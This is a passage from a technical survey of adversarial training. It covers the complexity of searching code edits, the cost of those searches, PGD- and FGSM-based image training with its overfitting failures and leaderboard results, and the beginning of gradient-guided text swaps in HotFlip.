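An edit sequence now spells out a string, and the loss is 1 exactly when all the automata accept that string. If no other code reads the variables, the edits also preserve the program's behaviour.

The proof still needs a value for k. If the largest of m automata has n states, there are at most nᵐ combinations of states. If a string reaches the same combination twice, removing the letters between the two visits leaves a shorter string that ends in the same combination. So if the automata accept any string in common, they accept one with fewer than nᵐ letters, and k = nᵐ is enough. In the example, nᵐ is 5³ = 125. A k-adversary has to use exactly k edits, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues add a second edit that changes nothing,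 which fills the rest of the sequence after the last letter.

The highest loss over all sequences of k edits is therefore 1 if the automata all accept a common string and 0 otherwise. A fast method for the inner maximisation would give a fast method for Kozen's problem and for every other problem in PSPACE.

### Unlimited edits as paths in a graph

Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, study models that identify who wrote a program. They drop the limit k, so the adversary may apply any number of edits. They represent the possible edits as a graph, with a node for every program and an arrow from x to z wherever a single edit turns x into z. A program's allowed set contains every program that can be reached from it by following arrows, and the inner maximisation searches this set for the program with the highest loss.

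One attack in the paper turns a `for` loop into a `while` loop, swaps one printing command for another and replaces 0 and 1 with `false` and `true`. The model then attributes the program to a different author. If the adversary can make or undo each of these changes independently, the program has eight versions. They form the corners of a cube in which each edge is one edit, and the attack follows three edges. A program with 20 loops, each of which can be written either way, has more than a million versions from the loop edit alone.

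In their proof, Wang and colleagues represent each program as a string of d bits and set the loss to 1 for programs that satisfy some condition and 0 for all others. The highest loss is then 1 exactly when some sequence of edits leads to a program that satisfies the condition. Deciding whether such a sequence exists is the reachability problem from model checking, the field that tests whether a system can ever enter a bad state. This problem is PSPACE-complete.

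Finding a path is easy for a computer when the whole graph is stored as a list of arrows. It becomes hard when a few short rules describe a graph too large to list. A text of 125 characters is 1,000 bits long, and there are about 10³⁰¹ bit strings of that length. The search is still hard in the worst case if the adversary can undo every edit. For example, sliding-block puzzles are PSPACE-hard even though players can undo every move.

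The fixed length d keeps the graph finite. Real edits can add dead statements indefinitely, which makes the allowed set infinite. There may then be no worst program, because each further statement might raise the loss slightly. Without a limit on length, rewriting rules can also simulate any computation, so for some lists of edits no algorithm can determine which programs are reachable.

Wang and colleagues' proof cites a reachability result that goes back to Kozen's theorem, so the two PSPACE results are closer to one argument applied in two settings than to independent findings.

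### Short sequences

Ramakrishnan and colleagues contrast their result with the NP-complete problem for images, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the search over programs belongs to a higher complexity class. The contrast depends on extremely long edit sequences. For 100 automata with 100 states each, k = nᵐ is 10²⁰⁰. This number has only 201 digits, so the problem has a short description, but nobody could apply that many edits.

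Suppose instead that k is at most a fixed power of the program's length, that a computer can apply each edit and calculate the loss quickly, and that the edits don't make the program grow too fast. The decision problem is whether some sequence of k edits raises the loss to at least a given value. This problem is in NP, because a computer can quickly check a proposed sequence by applying it and comparing the resulting loss with that value. The limit on growth is needed because an edit that doubled the program's length would make it about a trillion times as long after 40 applications.

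The automata problem becomes easier in the same way. Fernau, Hoffmann and Wehar (2021) note in *Finite Automata Intersection Non-Emptiness* that the problem with a limit on string length is PSPACE-complete if the limit is written in binary, and NP-complete if it is written in tally marks. Tally marks make the problem's description at least as long as the string, which rules out strings of exponential length. By Ramakrishnan and colleagues' construction, the search over edit sequences of polynomial length is then still NP-hard, like the search over pixels.

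The order of the edits also affects how hard the search is. The counting automata above read only one letter, so the adversary has no order to choose, and for such automata the problem is NP-complete even with no limit on length. Fernau and colleagues prove the same for all automata whose final state doesn't depend on the order of the letters. A solution can then be specified by how often each letter occurs, and even a huge count takes few digits to write. The PSPACE-hardness of this construction therefore comes from edits whose order changes the result.

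If k is fixed at 5, say, the search counts as polynomial, because a computer can try every sequence and the number of sequences grows as the fifth power of the number of choices for a single edit. That can still be far too many, and the exponent probably has to grow with k. Fernau and colleagues show that the automata problem is complete for the complexity class W[1] when the parameters are the number of automata and the length of the string. Most complexity theorists take this as strong evidence that the exponent of the input size in any algorithm's running time must grow with the parameters.

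### Constructed edits and trained models

Ramakrishnan and colleagues invented an edit for their proof that rewrites every variable at once according to tables taken from the automata. None of the eight edits in their experiments does anything similar. Wang and colleagues' theorem covers arbitrary relations between strings of bits, which need not resemble edits a programmer would recognise. Neither proof shows that the search is PSPACE-hard when the only edits allowed are renaming and adding dead statements. Lei and colleagues' result is closer to that case, because filling the holes of a program sketch with names is much like replacing words in a document.

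The zero-one loss is less artificial than the edits. A small network could compute it by adding up signals from the variables, much as Katz and colleagues' network adds up clause values. The loss is unhelpful to a search because it stays at 0 until all the automata accept. After five edits in the example, two of the three automata accept, yet the loss is still 0. An adversary that keeps whichever edit raises the loss therefore gets no guidance until the last letter. The cross-entropy of a trained model usually changes a little with every edit, which gives a search some guidance, though not always good guidance.

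Approximating the maximum is no easier in the worst case. The highest loss in both constructions is either 0 or 1, so a method guaranteed to find a loss of at least 1% of the maximum could still be used to answer the automata question. Fast methods with such a guarantee can exist only for narrower kinds of edits or models.

Both theorems also concern only the worst case. Katz and colleagues compare their problem to the satisfiability of logical formulas, which is NP-complete even though solvers often work well on the formulas that come up in practice. The theorems don't show whether typical programs and trained networks are among the hard instances, so that has to be measured.

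### Why the edits come from a fixed list

Ideally, the allowed set would contain every program equivalent to the original. Adversaries work from a list of edits instead because program equivalence is undecidable in general, as *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) notes when introducing a benchmark for equivalence checking.

Program equivalence is undecidable because, as Alan Turing proved in 1936, no algorithm can tell for every program P whether P ever halts. For any P, we can write two programs that each take a whole number n. One always returns 0. The other runs P for n steps and returns 1 if P has halted by then, and 0 if it hasn't. The two are equivalent exactly when P never halts, so an algorithm that decided equivalence could also decide whether any program halts.

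Testing does not get round this. If P halts after a billion steps, the two programs agree on every n below a billion.

With a fixed list of behaviour-preserving edits, nobody has to compare whole programs, because any sequence of these edits also preserves behaviour. However, the allowed set leaves out many equivalent programs. Renaming variables and converting loops will never turn one sorting method into a quite different one, even if both return the same sorted list. The highest loss over programs reachable through the listed edits is therefore only a lower bound on the highest loss over all equivalent programs.

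A longer list can reach more equivalent programs, but no finite list can reach them all. Suppose one did. To compare two programs that always halt, a computer could apply edits to one of them in every possible order until the other appeared, while also testing both on one input after another until their outputs differed. One of the two searches would have to succeed, so equivalence would be decidable for such programs, but the pair built from P shows that it is undecidable.

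Two particular programs can still be proved equivalent, even though program equivalence is undecidable in general. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), language models write such proofs for a benchmark of 100 equivalent pairs per programming language, and software checks each step. Such a proof could justify a rewrite that is not on any predefined list, but each program would need its own proof. The checking matters because the models accepted 27 of 411 claims that an automated solver refuted.

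## The size and running time of the search in practice

### Counting the candidates

Eight edits give an adversary 8 sequences of length 1, 64 of length 2 and 8ᵏ of length k. The holes add far more choices. If every edit leaves one hole and 10,000 names can fill it, each step offers 80,000 options instead of 8:

| Length | Edit sequences | Edit sequences with names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 80,000 |
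| 2 | 64 | 6.4 × 10⁹ |
| 3 | 512 | 5.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 32,768 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

A computer that scored a billion candidates per second would need about 100 million years for the bottom right entry. Numbers of this size are realistic. Seven of the eight edits that Ramakrishnan and colleagues use leave a hole, and their models' input vocabulary has 15,000 entries, which gives about 1.3 × 10²⁵ candidates of length 5. The count would be larger if it included the choice of variable or position.

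They avoid most of these candidates by enumerating only the edit sequences and using gradients to pick the names. That still leaves 32,768 program sketches of length 5 for each program, which was too many, so they tested their models on 10 random sequences. A sample of that size has a 0.03% chance of containing any particular sequence.

The counts overstate the number of different programs, because many edits do nothing to a given program. *Auto-SPT* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to design 20 new edits for Python. One edit worked on only 11 of 1,000 test programs, though every program had at least nine edits that worked. Nine edits give 59,049 sequences of length 5, compared with 3.2 million for all 20.

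Different sequences can also produce the same program. If the order of edits never mattered, the result would depend only on how often each edit occurs, and the 32,768 sequences would reduce to 792 combinations.

### Edits that enable, block or undo each other

The order of some edits matters. In the `sum` method, converting the `for` loop to a `while` loop enabled the edit that unrolls `while` loops. Converting it back undoes the first conversion and blocks unrolling. Renaming a variable a second time overwrites the first new name.

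An example with invented losses shows how this can make a simple search fail. A model sorts programs into two classes, and the adversary may apply two edits to a program with one `for` loop. Each edit can convert a `for` loop into a `while` loop, unroll a `while` loop by one step, or rename a variable that still has its original name. The loss on the unedited program is 0.30.

| First edit | Loss after first edit | Then convert | Then unroll | Then rename |
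|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Unroll | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Rename | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

A greedy search applies the single edit that raises the loss most, then repeats this on the new program. Here it renames one variable, then another, and ends with a loss of 0.50. The correct label still has a probability of 61%, so the search finds no error. But converting the loop and then unrolling it raises the loss to 1.20, which lowers the correct label's probability to 30% and makes the model wrong. The greedy search misses this pair of edits because the conversion alone slightly lowers the loss.

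Beam search keeps the best few programs at each step instead of just one. With room for two, it would keep the renamed program and the unchanged one, and would also miss the pair. The search in *XOXO* (2025), an attack on AI coding assistants, combines edits that lower the model's confidence. It relies on confidence falling steadily as edits accumulate, which does not happen here.

There is some evidence of such interactions in real models. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that unrolling a `while` loop did not by itself reduce the test performance of seq2seq, a model that reads a method as a sequence of tokens, but it made other edits more damaging when combined with them. They don't report by how much, and their list of edits doesn't include loop conversion, so this is not a confirmed case of the mechanism in the table. Still, an adversary who tested each edit separately and dropped the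 harmless ones would have lost a useful edit.

A single edit may leave the model's score unchanged, so Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) rejected simple hill climbing in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*. They instead used Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs, to generate sequences of up to five edits and score the resulting programs. The search averages the scores of the sequences that start with the same edit, makes the edit with the best average, then repeats the process from the edited program.

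In the example, two-edit sequences have an average loss of 0.62 if they start with the conversion, 0.45 if they start with renaming and 0.33 if they start with unrolling. The tree search would therefore convert the loop first. But the average can be low even when one pair of edits has a high loss. Suppose there were 30 possible second edits after the conversion, and all except unrolling gave a loss of 0.25. If the search tried each equally often, the average would be only 0.28, and the search would start with renaming instead. Quiring and colleagues have 36 kinds of edit, which form about 60 million sequences of length 5, so their search can sample only a small share of them.

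### Rewriting tools and model inputs

A gradient can help choose a name, because names have embeddings, but it can't pass through the edit itself, because a separate tool rewrites the program.

The effect of an edit on the model's input is also hard to predict. Quiring and colleagues attacked two authorship models, usually by changing fewer than five lines of code, but most successful attacks on one of the models altered about half of its features. That model weights each feature by how common it is, which spreads a small change over many features. The adversary therefore has to make an edit and score the result to learn its effect.

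Scoring a candidate requires rewriting its syntax tree, sometimes checking that the new program still works, and recomputing the model's input. Ramakrishnan and colleagues rewrite Java with Spoon and Python with Astor, while Quiring and colleagues build on the compiler front end Clang for C++. Wang and colleagues point out that the graphics processors (GPUs) that update the model cannot directly generate and check edited programs. During adversarial training, the GPUs would have to wait for the rewriting tools.

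Ramakrishnan and colleagues get round this by generating all the sketches before training starts, which they can do because sketches don't depend on the model's parameters. The worst names change as the parameters change, so the training software chooses new ones after every one or two passes through the data. Generating every sketch in advance is practical for single edits, where 150,000 training programs need at most 1.2 million sketches, but sequences of five edits would need 4.9 billion.

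### Published running times

Ramakrishnan and colleagues timed their test of code2seq on 20,000 programs with 10 sequences each. Generating the sketches took 10 minutes, filling the holes took 120 minutes and scoring the 200,000 finished programs took 60 minutes. At this rate, all 64 sequences of length 2 would take about 20 hours and all 512 of length 3 about a week. The 32,768 sequences of length 5 would take about 430 days for one test of one model. Most of the time goes into the gradient calculations that choose the names. The rewriting tool accounts for only 5%, so a faster tool would save little time.

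Tree search is much slower per program. Wang and colleagues report that the attack by Quiring and colleagues takes minutes to produce one adversarial example. Their training set has 1,428 files, so attacking each file once, one after another, would take about a day even at one minute per file. Standard adversarial training repeats the attack every time it updates the model.

Wang and colleagues therefore made several compromises. They started from a model already trained in the ordinary way, and they generated adversarial examples in parallel once per pass through the data, instead of at every update. They also cut the maximum depth of the search tree from 25 to 5 and the number of random trials at each node from 50 to 10. Adversarial training still took more than 20 days on a machine with 72 processor cores.

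Their own method reduces each program to a normal form before the model reads it. Normalising the whole data set took less than 12 hours on the same machine. They describe this as more than 40 times faster, but that figure covers only the time each method adds to ordinary training, which itself took up to 12 hours. With ordinary training included, normalisation was at least 20 times faster. Most of the advantage comes from normalising each training program only once, whereas adversarial examples go out of date when the model changes. New programs also need normalising before the model can classify them.

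Running the edited programs can cost even more than searching for the edits. The detector in *How to Train your Antivirus* reads a report on what a program did during 150 seconds in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. The paper's training method, AutoRobust, makes one change at a time and consults the detector after each. If every change required running an altered program, the training time in hours would be

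T = m × i × 150 / 3600

where m is the number of changes in each round of training and i is the number of rounds. With 15 rounds and between 50,000 and 200,000 changes per round, T lies between 31,250 and 125,000 hours, or 3.6 and 14.3 years. The paper gives an average of 7 years. That corresponds to about 100,000 changes per round, while the midpoint of the range would give 8.9 years. AutoRobust edits the reports directly instead, which took 45 hours on average, a reduction by a factor of about 1,360.

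The 7-year estimate assumes that only one program runs at a time. Running a hundred sandboxes in parallel could reduce it to about 26 days, but the estimate leaves out the work of building each altered program. The 45-hour figure assumes that an altered program could really produce each edited report. For example, if a change renames a file, the new name must replace the old one throughout the report. The researchers checked this by hand on a few programs.

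### Faster machines and longer sequences

The time that adversarial training spends on searching is roughly a product of four numbers:

programs × searches per program × candidates per search × time per candidate

Hardware and tools determine the last number. More processor cores, a faster parser or a quicker check of the program's behaviour all reduce it, and so does editing a report instead of running a program. Running searches in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the work. The number of searches per program depends on how often training refreshes its adversarial examples.

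Longer edit sequences increase the running time mainly by adding candidates, and the number added depends on the search method. Hooda and colleagues attack models that judge whether two programs do the same thing. They need about 0.04 seconds to apply an edit, test the new program and score it. Their beam search keeps five programs and tries four edits on each, so a step takes 0.8 seconds and 50 steps take 40 seconds. Trying every sequence would take about 40 seconds at length 5, where there are 1,024 sequences, and almost 12 hours at length 10. The beam search takes 8 seconds to reach length 10.

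The running time of beam search grows in proportion to the length of the edit sequence, but the method can miss the worst sequence. It is still slow for training. At 40 seconds per program, one pass through 150,000 programs would take 69 days if the searches ran one at a time.

Other methods save time by stopping early. The search in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) starts from a reduced pool of candidates, narrows after repeated failures and ends as soon as one candidate fools the model. Stopping there is enough for an attacker, who needs only one error, but the inner maximisation requires the highest loss, and the first successful candidate may have a much lower one.

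Faster machines only slightly increase the length of the edit sequences that can be enumerated completely. With eight edits to choose from and no holes, each additional edit in the sequence multiplies the work by eight. A speed-up of 1,360, as large as AutoRobust's, would therefore allow only three more edits. If each edit also had a hole with 10,000 possible names, the same speed-up would not allow even one more.

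## Training experiments on images

The search over images avoids most of the obstacles that slow the search over programs. Each pixel value can change by any amount up to ε, independently of the others, so the allowed set is a solid box centred on the original image (an ℓ∞ ball). The loss has a gradient almost everywhere in this box, and one forward and backward pass through the network gives the slope of the loss for every pixel value at once. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so one pass gives 3,072 slopes. An adversary attacking a program would have to make and score thousands of edits to get as much information.

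### One step along the gradient

Suppose first that the loss is linear in the pixel values:

L(x + δ) = L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here gᵢ is the slope for the i-th pixel value and δᵢ is the change to it, which must lie between −ε and ε. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, and it then equals ε|gᵢ|. The terms don't affect one another, so the adversary can maximise each separately. The highest possible gain in loss is therefore ε times the sum of the absolute slopes:

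ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

Suppose the loss is linear in three pixel values, with slopes of 3, −1 and 0.5, and each value can change by at most ε = 0.1. The loss rises most, by 0.45, when each value changes by 0.1 in the direction of its slope's sign, so the changes are +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1. The box around a CIFAR-10 image has about 10⁹²⁵ corners, and the same rule finds the best one without trying the others. The rule doesn't work for Lei and colleagues' word replacements, because the effect of one replacement depends on the others.

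The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the loss of any network as if it were linear around the original image:

δ = ε × sign(gradient of L(θ, x, y) with respect to x)

Goodfellow and colleagues used this step to make a network classify the panda as a gibbon. For a linear classifier with two labels, FGSM solves the inner maximisation exactly, because the cross-entropy rises with the wrong label's score minus the right label's, and this difference is linear in the input. In a deep network the slopes vary across the box, so a full step of size ε can overshoot.

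FGSM can overshoot and lower the loss it is meant to raise. For example, let the loss for a single-pixel image be 1 − (δ − 0.3)², where δ is the change to the pixel and lies between −1 and 1. At δ = 0 the loss is 0.91 and the slope is positive, so FGSM jumps to δ = 1, where the loss is only 0.51 and the model's prediction is better than before the attack.

### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after each small step of size α:

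new δ = clip( old δ + α × sign(gradient of L(θ, x + old δ, y) with respect to x) )

The clip function sets any value above ε to ε and any value below −ε to −ε. In the one-pixel example, steps of 0.25 take δ to 0.25, where the loss is 0.9975. The next step overshoots to 0.5, where the loss is 0.96, and the step after that returns δ to 0.25.

Adversarial training with PGD repeats the following loop:

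1. Take a batch of labelled images and choose a random starting δ inside the box for each.
2. Keep θ fixed and apply the PGD update N times to each δ.
3. Keep each δ fixed and take one gradient step on θ that lowers the loss on the altered images.

By Danskin's theorem, the third step lowers the worst loss if each δ is the only maximiser and the step is short enough. The loop computes N + 1 gradients per batch, compared with one in ordinary training.

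### A hundred thousand starting points

Mądry and colleagues tested both halves of the min-max problem on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. They ran PGD 100,000 times per image, starting each run from a random point in the box and continuing until the loss levelled off, which took only a few steps. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This was true of both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though the losses were much lower on the adversarially trained ones.

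The final images were about as far apart as random points in the box. The loss dipped along the straight line between any two of them, but its lowest value there was still well above the loss at a random point.

This is good evidence that PGD finds peaks of similar height, but it doesn't prove that any run finds the highest. A region half as wide as the box in every direction would fill about one part in 10⁹²⁵ of the volume of a CIFAR-10 box. Random starts would practically never land in that region, so PGD could find a peak there only if the gradient led to it from outside. Mądry and colleagues make the narrower conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD.

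They then trained networks against PGD. The MNIST attack used 40 steps of size 0.01, with ε = 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The CIFAR-10 attack used seven steps of size 2, with ε = 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Attack on the trained network | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
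| PGD with more steps | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

Adversarial training made the network much more robust. With ordinary training, the same MNIST network classified 99.2% of unaltered digits correctly, but only 6.4% under FGSM. The adversarially trained network's accuracy falls as the attack gets stronger, and even the bottom row is only an upper estimate of its robust accuracy.

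The size of the network also mattered. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. A boundary that separates the boxes around data points is more complicated than one that separates only the points, and a small network may be unable to represent it.

### Free and fast training

The CIFAR-10 training took about 80 hours, which led others to look for a faster search. Shafahi and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, noticed that one backward pass can give the gradients for both the pixels and the parameters. Their method uses the first to update δ and the second to update θ, repeating this m times on each batch. It cuts the number of passes through the data by a factor of m, so total computation stays near that of ordinary training. Each CIFAR-10 run took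 about 13 hours. Accuracy under a 20-step attack with ten restarts was 33.4% with m = 2, 40.7% with m = 4, 46.3% with m = 8 and 45.9% with m = 10. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.5% to 83.9% over the same range.

Free training also carries δ over from one batch to the next, even though the images change. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, doubted that an old δ helps with new images and guessed that the benefit came simply from not starting at zero. So they went back to FGSM and took its single step from a random point in the box. This takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

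They also borrowed a learning rate that rises and then falls, and lower-precision arithmetic, from a competition for fast training. All the CIFAR-10 results below use both techniques, and the test is a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts.

| Search during training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of ε from zero | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| One step of ε from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
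| One step of 1.25ε from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| One step of 2ε from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Free training, eight replays | 78.38% | 46.18% | 21 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

Wong and colleagues conclude that one-step training from a random point is as effective as PGD training. That is true compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for a different network and a weaker attack, but in Wong and colleagues' own table, PGD training is ahead by more than four points. The table also suggests that the search was not the main reason training was slow. With the search left at seven steps, the borrowed techniques cut PGD training from 80 hours to 69 minutes, though part of this may be due to the change of network. Replacing PGD with one step then cut the time by a further factor of less than six.

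The fast model scores slightly lower under a stronger test. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a score of 43.21% for it on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Two of the networks in the table have no measurable robustness, and one of them has the highest accuracy on unaltered images. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to resist only the one-step attack it trains on.

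Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had found a related problem when they applied one-step training to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their networks classified adversarial examples more accurately than unaltered images. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, and the networks had learned to exploit regularities in the resulting perturbations. Mądry and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained networks with FGSM at a large ε, and those networks were not robust to PGD.

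This failure can be detected by comparing accuracy under two attacks. Accuracy under the one-step training attack stays high or rises, while accuracy under a multi-step attack on held-out images drops to almost zero, usually within one pass through the data. The training loss does not show this drop. In the two-edit example, the search hid the true worst loss in the same way by always returning the first edit.

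*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) tracked the collapse by saving a CIFAR-10 network every 100 batches. Between two saved copies, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the one-step attack and PGD, which is 1 when they match and 0 when they are at right angles, also fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

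When measured more often, this cosine began to fall 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, and it was the only early warning Pan found. A weak multi-step attack gave no warning. Its three steps of 2/255 cannot cover the full allowed distance of 8/255, and accuracy under that attack appeared to rise to 86%.

Pan also explains why training doesn't recover. He compared the collapsed parameters with a running average of the parameters from earlier in training, which was still robust, and measured networks along the straight line between the two. Along that line, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared. The training loss therefore gives gradient descent almost no slope to follow back to the robust parameters.

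His remedy is to reset the parameters to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops sharply. He applied it to a one-step method with extra loss terms that keep the predictions for the original and altered image close together. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets and none collapsed with them, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. The resets failed on plain FGSM training because the average drifts there too. Catastrophic overfitting remains a standard obstacle for methods that use little compute, and *SORA* (2026) includes plain FGSM training as a baseline for judging whether other methods overcome it.

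### Robust overfitting

Training with a good search can also fail, but more slowly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained networks against PGD for the usual long schedule and tested them throughout. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a ten-step attack peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. The PGD-trained network in Robey and colleagues' comparison declined in the same way.

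Here the warning sign is that the adversarial loss keeps falling on the training images while it rises on the test images. Training with a multi-step attack doesn't prevent this, because the network does become more robust on the training images. This rarely happens in ordinary training, where developers usually train for as long as they can and test accuracy holds up.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the copy of the network that did best on held-out images. Rice and colleagues also tried smoother learning-rate schedules, penalties on large parameters and several ways of distorting the training images, but none of these on its own beat early stopping. Extra unlabelled images were a partial exception, since they gave better networks at some points in training, although the results fluctuated from one pass to the next.

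Rice and colleagues found that stopping plain PGD training early matched almost all of the gains that several newer methods had reported over it. They chose the stopping point by looking at the test set, which makes the result look somewhat better than it is, but the reported results for the best-known of those methods relied on the same kind of choice.

### TRADES

That method was TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019. It changes the objective and leaves the search much as it was. Errors under attack are of two kinds: images that the model gets wrong anyway, and images that it gets right until an allowed change moves them across a boundary. TRADES has a term for each:

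min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + β × max over δ in S of D(θ, x, x + δ) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. D measures how much the model's probabilities for x + δ differ from its probabilities for x, and is 0 if they are identical. The inner search looks for the change that shifts the prediction most, without using the correct label. PGD can still carry out this search, with D in place of the loss.

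A larger β puts more weight on stable predictions and less on correct ones, so it usually raises robust accuracy and lowers accuracy on unaltered images, but the gain in robust accuracy has limits. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song et al., 2025), raising β from 2 to 3 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 94.4% and left robust accuracy almost unchanged at 71.3%. At β = 6 both were lower, at 93.1% and 70.7%.

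Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with their method, TRADES, and people took this as a clear advance on PGD training. However, PGD training with early stopping reached 56.8% under the same kind of attack. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES training to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. TRADES is still used, and two of the strongest recent CIFAR-10 results come from networks trained with it.

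### Leading results in 2025 and 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 186 models on RobustBench in July 2026. The best CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 75.28% at ε = 8/255, and the best ImageNet model had 62.12% at ε = 4/255. Both date from 2024, as do the newest entries on the list, so the leaderboard may be behind the literature. It is behind for ImageNet, where *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024; not the Wang and colleagues who normalise programs) had already reported 71.0% under AutoAttack at the same ε. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues (2025) reported 74.97%, slightly below the leaderboard's best.

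Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. The leading robust model on CIFAR-10 classifies 93.6% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, and found that the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

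The leading results come mainly from more data and computation, rather than a better inner search. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps on CIFAR-10 in 2017. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten steps and reached 73.71%, and Wu and colleagues also used ten. The original CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, while Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million samples, most of them produced by an image generator.

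Wu and colleagues' experiments help to separate the causes. They used a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Trained only on the original images, it reached 56.9% under a 40-step PGD attack. With nine generated images for every original one, it reached 73.8%. Size and training time added less, at least separately:

| Network and training length | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
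|---|---|
| Smaller network, 2,000 passes | 71.31% |
| Larger network, 2,000 passes | 72.17% |
| Smaller network, 6,000 passes | 72.52% |
| Larger network, 10,000 passes | 74.97% |

Wu and colleagues didn't use early stopping for any of these runs, and the longer ones did better. With 50 million generated images, robust overfitting no longer seems to be a problem.

On ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion images. They made this feasible by reducing the computation needed for the search. Most of the training used small versions of the images and a single PGD step, and only a short final stage used full-size images and three steps. In trials with a smaller network, they varied the number of steps and measured accuracy under a 20-step attack. Using one, two or three steps in the main stage gave accuracies of 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5%.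 In the final stage, the second step added 1.7 points and the third only 0.2. In these trials, extra PGD steps soon stopped improving accuracy enough to justify the added computation, though a much stronger search might still help.

Changes to the network account for some of the rest. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) reports significant gains from small alterations, such as using convolutions instead of simple patches in the first layers. The RobustBench leaders use *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which modifies the network after adversarial training has finished. It inserts an operation before each activation function that replaces values close to their average with the average, which blocks small variations. The CIFAR-10 leader has the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, and its robust accuracy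 is about 1.6 points higher.

More data and larger networks won't be enough to finish the job, on Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted a formula to the resulting losses. For generated images as good as real ones, it reduces to

loss = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E remains, and it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Even matching human performance, which they put at about the same level, would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs current in 2024.

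The remaining 10% may be due to the altered images rather than the networks. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled the best network. They could not reliably recognise the labelled object in 727 of them, and some of these clearly showed a different object. Three colleagues are a small sample, and the attack was aimed at the network rather than at them. Still, a change of 8/255 per pixel can apparently sometimes turn a picture of a horse into one of something else, in which case a reasonable answer from the model is counted as an error.

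## Training experiments on text

An adversary that edits text must replace whole words or characters with others from a finite list. If 30 words in a document have three synonyms each, the document has 4³⁰ versions, or about 10¹⁸. Researchers approximate the maximum loss over these versions in two ways. Some search among real texts and use gradients only to decide which swaps to try. Others let the embeddings vary continuously and train on the worst ones they find, even when those match no text.

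### Estimating the effect of a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, rank character swaps with a single gradient. Their model receives each character as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for that character and a 0 for every other character in the alphabet. One backward pass gives the slope of the loss for every entry of every vector. Replacing character a with character b at position i lowers a's entry from 1 to 0 and raises b's from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in loss is

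estimated change = gᵢ(b) − gᵢ(a)

where gᵢ(b) is the slope for b's entry at position i. Take the text "ab" and an alphabet of three letters, with these slopes:

| Position | Slope for a | Slope for b | Slope for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (now a) | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
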